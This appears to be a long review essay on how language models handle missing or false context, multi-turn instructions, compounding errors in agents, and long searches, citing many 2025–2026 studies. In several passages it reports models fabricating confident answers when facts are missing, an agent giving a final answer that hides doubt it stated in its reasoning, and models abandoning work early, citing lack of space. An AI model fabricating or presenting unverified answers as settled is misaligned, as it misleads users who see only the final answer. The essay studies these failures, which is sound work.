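A model can be good at finding facts that are in the documents but bad at recognising that a fact is missing. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered 91.5% of the questions about facts in a single document, and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%. But GLM's fabrication rate was 3.4%, while Llama's was 49.5%.

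Finding a fact takes one good match, but recognizing that a fact is missing is a different ability because the model has to reject every near match, including records that share a name or a date with the question. A model that always returned the closest match could get a perfect score on questions whose answers are in the input and still fabricate an answer to every question whose answer is missing. Tests whose answers are all in the input can't detect this fabrication, and they include the retrieval tests on which the newest models score above 95%.

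Roig suspects that resistance to fabrication comes from training, because a model's family predicted it better than its size did. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40.0% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 26.5% with 405 billion, but the 70-billion version did worse than both. The evidence is indirect because the study did not compare training methods.

### True passages about the wrong thing

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) compares incomplete evidence with false evidence on the same questions. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, for example, the incomplete passage might give the true figure for 1 January 2016, while the false passage gives that same figure for 2015. Both passages point to the same wrong answer, which the researchers call the lure. Each of the 959 questions has five options, including "Insufficient information".

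The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they used only the questions it had answered correctly without a passage, so that a switch to the lure would be due to the passage. The table shows how often the models chose the lure.

| Misleading passage | Alone | After the correct passage | Before the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
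| False | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the harm from true but inapplicable text. The two don't conflict, and the correct passage plainly answers the question. When the other passage was false and contradicted the correct one, their order mattered. Averaged over both orders, the models still answered 77.1% of these questions correctly, but they chose the lure almost ten times as often when the false passage came first. The passages followed the question, so the first passage was also closer to it, and either coming first or being closer could explain the difference.

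One model raised the 29.3% average considerably. OLMo 2 13B chose the lure 72.8% of the time, while the other five averaged 20.6%. Some of the "known" answers were also lucky guesses. On a sample of 200 questions, the researchers kept only those that a model got right with the options in three different orders. This lowered the lure rate from 27.7% to 18.4% for the true passages. For the false ones, the rate fell from 71.1% to 55.3%, so a single false sentence still changed more than half of the answers that the models apparently knew.

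The context can also answer only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that a good reply would then answer that part and abstain on the rest, but that the usual tests score one answer per question.

### Telling a model to abstain

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to abstain when the documents don't contain the answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested this on three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) and found that it worked well when evidence was missing but much less well when evidence was false. Each question came with five passages. In the "missing" condition, these were the highest-ranked search results that didn't contain the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one passage had originally contained the answer, but Setiawan had replaced the answer with a similar, incorrect one. For example,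 a passage that had named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song now named Anne Archer.

When instructed to abstain if the context lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name or date. The table compares this instruction with other approaches.

| Approach | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with correct passages |
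|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction, with reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

When the passages were correct, the instruction also stopped the models from giving 378 answers they had given without it, and nearly half of those had been right. The two checks against memory gave much better protection, but they only work when the model can already answer correctly, which is when documents are least useful.

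According to Setiawan, the instruction makes models check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. The passage about Anne Archer is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. For the same reason, the P(Sufficient) measure from the city-guessing game might detect a missing fact but would not detect a false one. Setiawan also claims that misleading context makes the model sure of its answer, but the evidence given is how often the models answered and what they said, which does not measure confidence.

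Repeating the planted name also may not always be a failure. All the prompts told the models to answer using only the provided context, and a model that followed that instruction would say "Anne Archer". The scoring counted every answer in the misleading condition as an error, even the few that gave the true name from memory.

Wang and colleagues tested a stricter instruction, which told models to use only passages that applied to the question, not to correct them from memory, and to abstain if applicable passages were missing or in conflict. With a true but inapplicable passage alone, the results changed as follows:

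| Response | Original prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Lure | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Abstention | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct answer | 56.8% | 7.0% |

The instruction halved the errors, but the models also stopped giving most of the correct answers they could otherwise give. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. A lawyer who wants only what the contract says would prefer the results in the second column, but someone looking up a minimum wage might not. When the correct passage was the only one, the instruction made the results worse for both users, reducing correct answers from 98.7% to 91.3%.

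Other wording in the context can also change how often models abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an earlier confident claim from the assistant lowered the abstention rate of Google's Gemma model by 31.9 points when the evidence neither supported nor refuted the claim. An insistent user raised the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss by 41.3 points, but the user had asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply that it couldn't do so counted as abstention.

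### Removing the right answer from a medical test

In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues measured abstention and confidence together. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and accepted only that answer.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
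|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

(The table omits a fifth model, Llama 3 8B, because its published figures contradict each other. They put its wrong answers at 79.8% of the total and its confident wrong answers at 82.8%.)

GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o did, but with lower confidence. Removing the right answer lowered GPT-5's average confidence by about 12 points, from 80.9% on the original questions, compared with less than 5 points for GPT-4o. Only about 23% of GPT-5's wrong choices had confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 would have seemed the least reliable of the four models to a user who saw only its choices, but seeing its confidence would have given the user some warning, even though it was still badly overconfident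 on average.

The test poorly simulates missing clinical information. The researchers removed the correct option but left every detail of the case in place, so the models still had enough information to determine the answer. The abstention option was therefore arguably false, and "None of the above" would have been accurate. The test also never offered the abstention option alongside the correct answer, so the results can't show how often models would have abstained even with the correct answer available.

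*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) makes that comparison with eight newer models, using questions on Arctic science. When a wrong option replaced the right one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically reliable for only two models. Abstention varied much more between models. With the right answer available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. A model can therefore abstain often because it is generally reluctant to answer, even if it has little ability to tell when the answer is missing.

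### Why related text prompts an answer

Models probably make many of these errors because they treat text on the right topic as a sign that the answer is there. In ordinary documents and most training questions, it usually is. Joren and colleagues similarly suggest that any contextual information may raise a model's confidence, but they did not measure confidence with and without documents.

Setiawan's missing condition shows that relevant passages alone were evidently not enough to make the models answer. All five passages were on topic, yet even without an instruction to abstain, the Llama and Qwen models answered less than 4% of the questions. (Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered 27% in one of the two question sets.) The format may have encouraged caution, because every reply had to state whether the model was answering or abstaining. Still, the models answered far more often when one of the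 passages made the kind of statement the question asked for. Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the lure was most effective when the passage matched the question in every detail and less effective when the year, place or person was different.

Part of the problem is that models overlook such differences. In a separate task, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each passage applied to the question. The models recognised the inapplicable ones only 62.4% of the time, although each passage stated its year, place or subject outright. They chose the lure on 66.1% of the questions where they had wrongly judged the passage applicable, and on 20.3% of those where they had judged it correctly. The judgement and the answer came from separate requests, so a model that spotted the mismatch in one may have missed it in the other.

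Some evidence suggests that training is a cause. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a new base model that came to rely too heavily on supplied documents after training on artificial long-context data in which every question-answering example drew on them. Scoring rules that give no credit for abstaining would strengthen the same habit. But these studies infer the mechanism from models' answers, and none has traced it inside a model or shown how much of the fabrication at 200,000 tokens it explains.

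## How early errors carry through long conversations and many-step tasks

A false statement in the context can also come from the model itself. The model processes its own earlier words by the same mechanism as the user's instructions, so it can use a wrong intermediate result as a premise for the next step. It may even give that result extra weight, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own.

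### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models do when a user reveals the requirements of a task over several messages. ICLR (2026), a major machine-learning conference, later gave the paper one of its outstanding paper awards. The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into short pieces that together contain the same information. One of them, a school mathematics problem, became five pieces:

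- How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
- The fight is with his sister.
- He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
- He wants 60 in total.
- Two melt every 15 minutes.

If a model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will probably be three hours. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever piece best fit the conversation. The tested model got no warning that the first message was incomplete. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list. They tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each setting, for more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows average scores calculated from the paper's results for each model.

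| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Calls to other software | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Captions for tables | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries of documents (13 models) | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

The first four rows are percentages of correct answers, while captions and summaries have their own scoring scales. With all the pieces in one message, models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording did little damage. When the pieces came over several messages, the average loss was 39%. This is a relative loss, averaged over models and tasks. (The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which doesn't match its own results. Across the six tasks, the scores average about 66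 before the split and 39 after it.)

The models did worse when the instruction was spread over several messages, despite having more chances to answer. According to the conference version (Laban et al., 2026), a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt, but had only one attempt when it received the complete instruction at once.

Splitting a task over several messages doesn't always lower a model's score. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they received it whole, because new sentences didn't change the translation of earlier ones. In the other tasks, a new piece could make an earlier answer wrong, and splitting the task over even two messages made both models much less reliable.

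### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into lower ability and higher unreliability. They scored ten runs of a model on each instruction and used the 90th percentile, which is close to its best run, to measure ability, which they call aptitude. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages, ability fell by an average of 16% (15% in the conference version) and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

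So the models could often still do the task, but not dependably. However, the division makes the loss of ability look smaller than many readers would expect. On a task with only right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten gets the same ability score as one that succeeds in all ten, and the whole difference between them counts as unreliability.

Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice didn't make them reliable in conversations. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 points to 2.8, but in conversations it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user had the lowest setting too. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word early in a conversation can change the reply, then the next message and eventually the answer.

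### Answers that come too soon

The models often gave a complete answer before they had enough information, then kept parts of it when the missing information arrived. On the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when a model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. For GPT-4o, the scores were 36.0 and 90.4. Laban and colleagues argue that early answers contain assumptions about the missing details, and that models later treat these assumptions as part of what the user asked for. They also found that answers grew longer over the conversation and that models made too little use of the messages in the middle.

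The researchers did not control when a model answered, so some of that difference may come from the problems themselves. For example, a model may wait longer when it is easy to see what information is missing. A better test of whether earlier replies do harm is to repeat all the pieces in a final message, which gives the model the same information as the single-message control. GPT-4o scored 76.6 with this reminder, compared with 59.1 without it and 90.9 when the conversation started with the full list. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 66.5, 50.4 and 84.4. The reminder recovered about half of the loss. The remaining 14 to 18 points came from the earlier conversation, which included the model's premature answers but also made the context longer, so the models' mistakes may not account for all of the remaining loss.

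Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. They argue that the models are capable enough, and report that a method aimed at this mismatch considerably reduced the loss in performance. Their explanation fits the original findings better than the papers' disagreement suggests, because a model that answers too early is guessing what the user wants. *Found in Conversation* (2026) points to training. Its researchers trained five models to reproduce their own single-message behaviour in conversations, which largely closed the performance gap between the two settings. The tests had only about 100 instructions per task, and one small model got worse at single-message instructions after the training.

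Laban's team has repeated the experiment on newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so this doesn't establish how much the best models of late 2026 lose. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative, since they never changed their minds and always supplied everything the model needed by the end.

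None of these experiments measured confidence, so a premature answer is not necessarily an overconfident one.

### False claims from the user

A false premise can also come from a user who keeps repeating it. University of Arizona News describes a 2026 *Scientific Reports* study in which Marvin Slepian and colleagues tested seven models in long conversations containing repeated false statements (*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*). GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least, and all seven were more susceptible on obscure topics.

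Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so repetition didn't steadily make them more likely to accept it. A user's impression would depend on when the conversation ended. The researchers also tested increasingly argumentative prompts. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable, but mostly because it tended to reply with sarcasm that the researchers could not reliably interpret.

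The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. All of the models are old by late 2026, even DeepSeek-R1, which dates from January 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

Four of the seven models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance, which shows that an error in the context need not be permanent, at least when the user prompts the model to reconsider. But a correction rate doesn't measure the risk that a model will abandon a right answer. When Tran asked the model to answer again, it replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

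### The arithmetic of many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps without a user to question any of them. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, then

probability that n steps all succeed = pⁿ

The number of steps at which the probability of success falls to s is

n = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
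|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent that is right 99% of the time on single steps will fail most tasks of 100 steps. But each tenfold reduction in its error rate lets it complete tasks about ten times longer, a point Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it increases the task length the agent has an even chance of completing from 69 steps to 693.

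The formula assumes that the success rate stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects an error, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the first assumption with a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "table" is 14 and "river" is −6, the total after those two words is 8.

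In the first experiment, nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn when answering without written reasoning. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A constant success rate of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model was almost perfect at first, so its accuracy must have dropped soon afterwards.

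### Errors planted in the history

Accuracy might drop because the conversation is longer or because the model has already made mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the model's earlier answers, varying the share that were wrong while keeping the format and number of turns the same. They measured accuracy at turn 100, and counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

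Both length and earlier errors reduced accuracy. Even with an error-free history, the models in the first experiment were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history. They call this *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors once its context contains its own earlier errors. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they became less accurate as the planted error rate rose.

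Early errors probably carry forward because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text the way it has been going, and a conversation full of wrong totals is most plausibly followed by another wrong total. The same ability lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. If this explanation is right, models that predict text better may also be better at imitating their own mistakes.

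Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first error, because there are no earlier errors to imitate. The chance of a flawless run depends only on how accurate the model is after a correct history, so Qwen3-32B's failure to get through 15 turns without a mistake must have other causes. After the first error, self-conditioning makes further errors more likely, which is especially harmful in tasks where an agent could otherwise have corrected the first one.

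Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that training by rewards may teach a model to get the answer right rather than to continue the text. The other is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer to their previous answers.

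This result seems to conflict with that of Laban and colleagues, whose two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much in conversations as the other models did. The tasks may explain the difference. Each turn of the running-total task states exactly what to do, so careful work on that turn is enough, but when instructions are split across turns, the model lacks information that more reasoning can't supply. The two reasoning models also wrote replies 33% longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

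Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one reply. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the large models managed no more than six words. The table shows the results for four reasoning models from 2025 and the constant success rate that would produce each result under the formula.

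| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first and last models differ by less than 0.2 points per step, but one could handle a list 18 times as long as the other. A simple program would do this task perfectly, so an agent with a code tool would not need to rely on the model's own addition, but it would still have to call the right tool with the right input each time.

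To see whether self-conditioning occurs in ordinary agent work, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need research with tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping task, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it has no better option, so these figures are weak evidence of self-conditioning. Only the experiment with planted errors shows that the errors themselves do harm.

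### Recovery from errors

The formula also leaves out recovery. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. Its effective success rate per step is then

p + (1 − p) × r

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this comes to 0.999. An agent that makes an error in one step out of a hundred but repairs nine in ten of them can therefore work as long as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. So an agent that can run a test or see an error message may do far better than you would expect from its raw error rate. The calculation assumes that repairs never break anything that was right and that an unrepaired error doesn't make the next one more likely.

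Telling models to check their own work helped little in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma models that reasoned step by step improved at first, but the checks used up so much of the context window that accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. When a check relies on the same unreliable skill as the task, it adds another step at which the model can fail.

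Hiding old errors worked better. A Gemma model stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context. The method suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A coding agent may need a decision made hours earlier, which this method could remove from its context.

### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each task, then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that time. The *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed in half of its attempts. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns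 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A 50% horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that someone can safely leave an agent alone for 16 hours. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared agents to radioactive atoms, which have the same chance of decaying at every moment. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, then

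probability of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T)

where T is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon follows from setting this equal to 0.8, which gives t = 0.32 × T. For 99% success, t is only about 0.014 × T. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

Later analyses found that a constant failure rate fits the data less well than a falling one. They used the curve

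probability of success = exp(−(t / c)^k)

where c sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an estimate by Hamilton of between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. It also quotes Ord's conclusion, in 2026, that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

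For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate means a shorter 80% horizon. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32^(1/k), which is 0.28 when k is 0.9 and only 0.15 when k is 0.6. On the lower estimate of k, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of less than two and a half hours. Compared with what a constant failure rate predicts, more of its failures would come early, and agents that got through the early part of a task would do better on the rest.

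A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate fall over time even if agents don't become more reliable as they work, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out. The falling rate therefore doesn't necessarily contradict self-conditioning. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and 5% in each hour of an easy one, and half the tasks are hard. In the first hour, 27.5% of attempts fail. Most of the remaining attempts are on easy tasks, so the failure rate in the second hour is only 20.5%, although the chance of failure hasn't changed for either kind of task. A curve that combines different tasks can't distinguish between the two explanations, but many runs on the same tasks could.

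METR's curves therefore can't be used to tell whether an agent's early errors cause later ones. They also measure only success, and as with most benchmarks, an agent gets no credit for admitting that it failed.

### Uncertainty in long generated text

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found that base models' next-token probabilities become less concentrated over a long text, so the models don't simply grow more certain as they write. The paper measured *entropy*, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits.

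The researchers gave models with up to 72 billion parameters the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program and had them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token rose as the generated text got longer. When the models instead read a human continuation, the average *log loss*, a measure of how improbable the model rated each actual token, stayed level or fell slightly. Length alone therefore does not explain why the models became less certain as they continued their own text.

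Cao and colleagues use a simplified model to show one way errors might accumulate. A language model sometimes produces a token that appeared only once in its training data. It has learned little about what follows such a token, so its next choices become more uncertain and the text can go off course. More training data helps slowly, because ordinary language always contains more rare items. In the experiments, larger models lost certainty at about the same rate as smaller ones on Wikipedia text and stories, though they did better on code.

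Most people use models that have also had post-training, which can change their behavior. Cao and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions lowered their entropy, and in the largest models it became too low compared with their log loss on human text. A large chat model may therefore be too certain of its next word where its base version would have become too uncertain. Neither result directly measures confidence in an answer, because entropy and token probability both concern the choice of words.

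## When long searches make models less sure, and what shortening the context does

Long web searches provide the strongest evidence that longer contexts don't always bring more confident errors. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* that agents in long searches often gave up, or gave wrong answers that they had already doubted in their reasoning. They tested four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5) with context windows of about 200,000 or 256,000 tokens, and let each agent search and read pages for up to 100 turns. The questions came from BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, which use the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents.

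### Four ways a search can end

The researchers classified each run by its answer and by the last reasoning before it:

- **Confident answer:** the reasoning treats every condition in the question as met.
- **Uncertain answer:** the agent gives a clear answer, but its reasoning admits that something remains unverified.
- **Giving up:** the agent says it can't solve the problem.
- **No answer:** the agent reaches the limit on context or turns first.

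Another language model assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of a sample of 300 runs. The table shows averages of the paper's figures for the four models.

| Ending | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 34.7% | 57.7% | 53.9% |
| Uncertain and right | 2.7% | 12.4% | 1.8% |
| Confident and wrong | 10.2% | 2.2% | 25.9% |
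| Uncertain and wrong | 31.9% | 6.5% | 12.9% |
| Gave up | 20.6% | 16.5% | 5.6% |
| No answer | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

On BrowseComp, about 84% of failures were what Xia and colleagues call *inconclusive search failures*, meaning the model either gave an uncertain wrong answer or gave up. On xbench-DeepSearch, most failures were confident wrong answers for all four models. Searches there also tended to be shorter. For example, Qwen3.5 made 12.5 tool calls per question on xbench-DeepSearch and 21.7 on BrowseComp.

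Within each benchmark, accuracy also dropped sharply as runs got longer. Confident wrong answers were more common in short runs, while most long runs ended with the agent gian uncertain wrong answer or giving up. The agents stopped well before their context windows were full, and on BrowseComp no run reached either limit.

A user who sees only the final answer may never see this doubt. One question asked who in 2005 governed the state that had its country's lowest population density and a long border with a neighbouring state. The agent assumed that the country was the United States and chose Alaska. It noted in its reasoning that Alaska borders no other state, but its final answer was simply "Frank H. Murkowski". The correct answer was Shilendra Kumar Singh, a governor in India. The study counts the agent's answer as uncertain.

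The researchers left out closed models such as GPT and Claude because these usually encrypt their reasoning. The results therefore don't show whether those models also become less sure in long searches.

### Failed attempts, length and difficulty

An agent stops searching once it finds the answer, so most long runs involve hard questions or a bad start. Lower accuracy in long runs could therefore come from difficulty rather than length.

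To check this, Xia and colleagues ran each question five times and grouped the questions by how often the model succeeded. Inconclusive failures were common even on questions that a model got right at least 80% of the time, particularly on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, so agents were giving up on some questions they could solve in another attempt. The failed runs may have become long because the agents followed a bad lead early on, so this doesn't prove that the length of the context made them stop.

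The researchers also had a model judge whether each step showed repeated failure or lack of progress, and they called the share of steps that did the *struggle score*. Inconclusive failures were generally more common at higher scores among runs of similar length, and in longer runs among those with similar scores. The link with the score is partly circular, because a statement that the agent still can't find the answer counts as struggle, and giving up is defined by much the same statement.

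Telling the agents to keep searching made almost no difference. Xia and colleagues prompted two of the models to continue after an inconclusive failure, up to twice per run. On BrowseComp, the failure rate fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. They suggest that the prompt had little effect because all the failed searches were still in the context. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely. The test can't rule out that the agents had run out of useful approaches.

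Better evidence comes from an experiment that kept the questions the same but shortened the context by having Qwen3.5 summarise its work whenever the context reached a set length.

| Context length that triggers a summary | Inconclusive failures | No answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 53.4% | 0% | 35.0% |
| 64,000 tokens | 20.2% | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| 48,000 tokens | 7.2% | 26.4% | 45.2% |
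| 32,000 tokens | 2.4% | 38.0% | 46.6% |

The difficulty of the questions can't explain these differences, so something in the accumulated context must have contributed to the inconclusive failures. But a summary both shortens the context and rewrites the record of failed attempts, so we can't tell from this experiment which change mattered. Replacing the failed attempts with neutral text of the same length would separate the two effects. Accuracy hardly changed between the three thresholds, and more frequent summaries mainly replaced inconclusive failures with runs that never finished.

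### Context anxiety

Models may also stop early because they predict that they will run out of context. Engineers at the software company Cognition called this *context anxiety* when they saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 change its behaviour near its token limit. The term describes what a model does and writes, without implying that it has feelings.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 discs need 4,095. Other models then searched the six models' reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write.

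Igbinedion and colleagues attributed 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's to context anxiety, but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. After adjusting for the model and the number of discs, accuracy was about 15 points lower when the reasoning contained remarks expressing context anxiety. Models that made these remarks overestimated the length of their answers by 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. They conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up, but they asked for the estimate after the model had answered, so the result shows only a correlation.

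Some of the worry about length was justified. By the paper's own figures, a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move, or about 102,000 tokens for 12 discs, and the researchers allowed it 64,000. (The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these puzzles, which would be impossible if 25 tokens were accurate.)

Training can reduce the behaviour, but this may not make the model much more accurate. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on correct reasoning without any remarks about length. On puzzles with seven discs, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, while accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle in 30 to two. Accuracy rose more on a second task, finding a path through a small grid, from 3.3% to 30.0%. But training on all correct reasoning, including examples with anxious remarks, raised accuracy on that task to 23.3%,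 so most of the gain didn't depend on removing the remarks.

Some models therefore fairly clearly cut their work short and cite a lack of space, but it is less clear why they do so or how much accuracy they lose. The measurement is also imprecise. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which reasoning showed context anxiety. Compared with their consensus, the automatic detector missed 20% of the cases and wrongly flagged about 21% of the reasoning that did not show it.

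In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) report related behaviour in newer models. They gave four models a tool for summarising parts of their own context and warned them when the context was nearly full. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded to the warning by answering, while the other three mostly summarised and continued. The study doesn't report whether Opus expressed doubt in those answers.

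Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" differently, to mean a model's habit of summarising too early. When Kimi K3 wasn't told to wait until the context was 85% full, it typically made its first summary at 29% of a 128,000-token limit. At limits of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without that instruction than with ordinary automatic summaries.

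### Compaction, trimming and sub-agents

*Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual procedure for compaction, in which the agent has to wait for the summary:

1. The context reaches a set length, often 90% to 95% of the window.
2. The agent pauses while a model writes a summary of the work so far.
3. The summary replaces the earlier context. Some systems also keep the original instructions or the latest messages.
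4. The agent resumes work. At the next compaction, the model summarises the previous summary together with the newer work.

*Trimming* deletes text instead of rewriting it. Xia and colleagues tested one version that deletes all but the latest tool result once the context reaches a set length, and another that keeps the latest three turns in full and deletes older tool results. They also combined the second with summaries.

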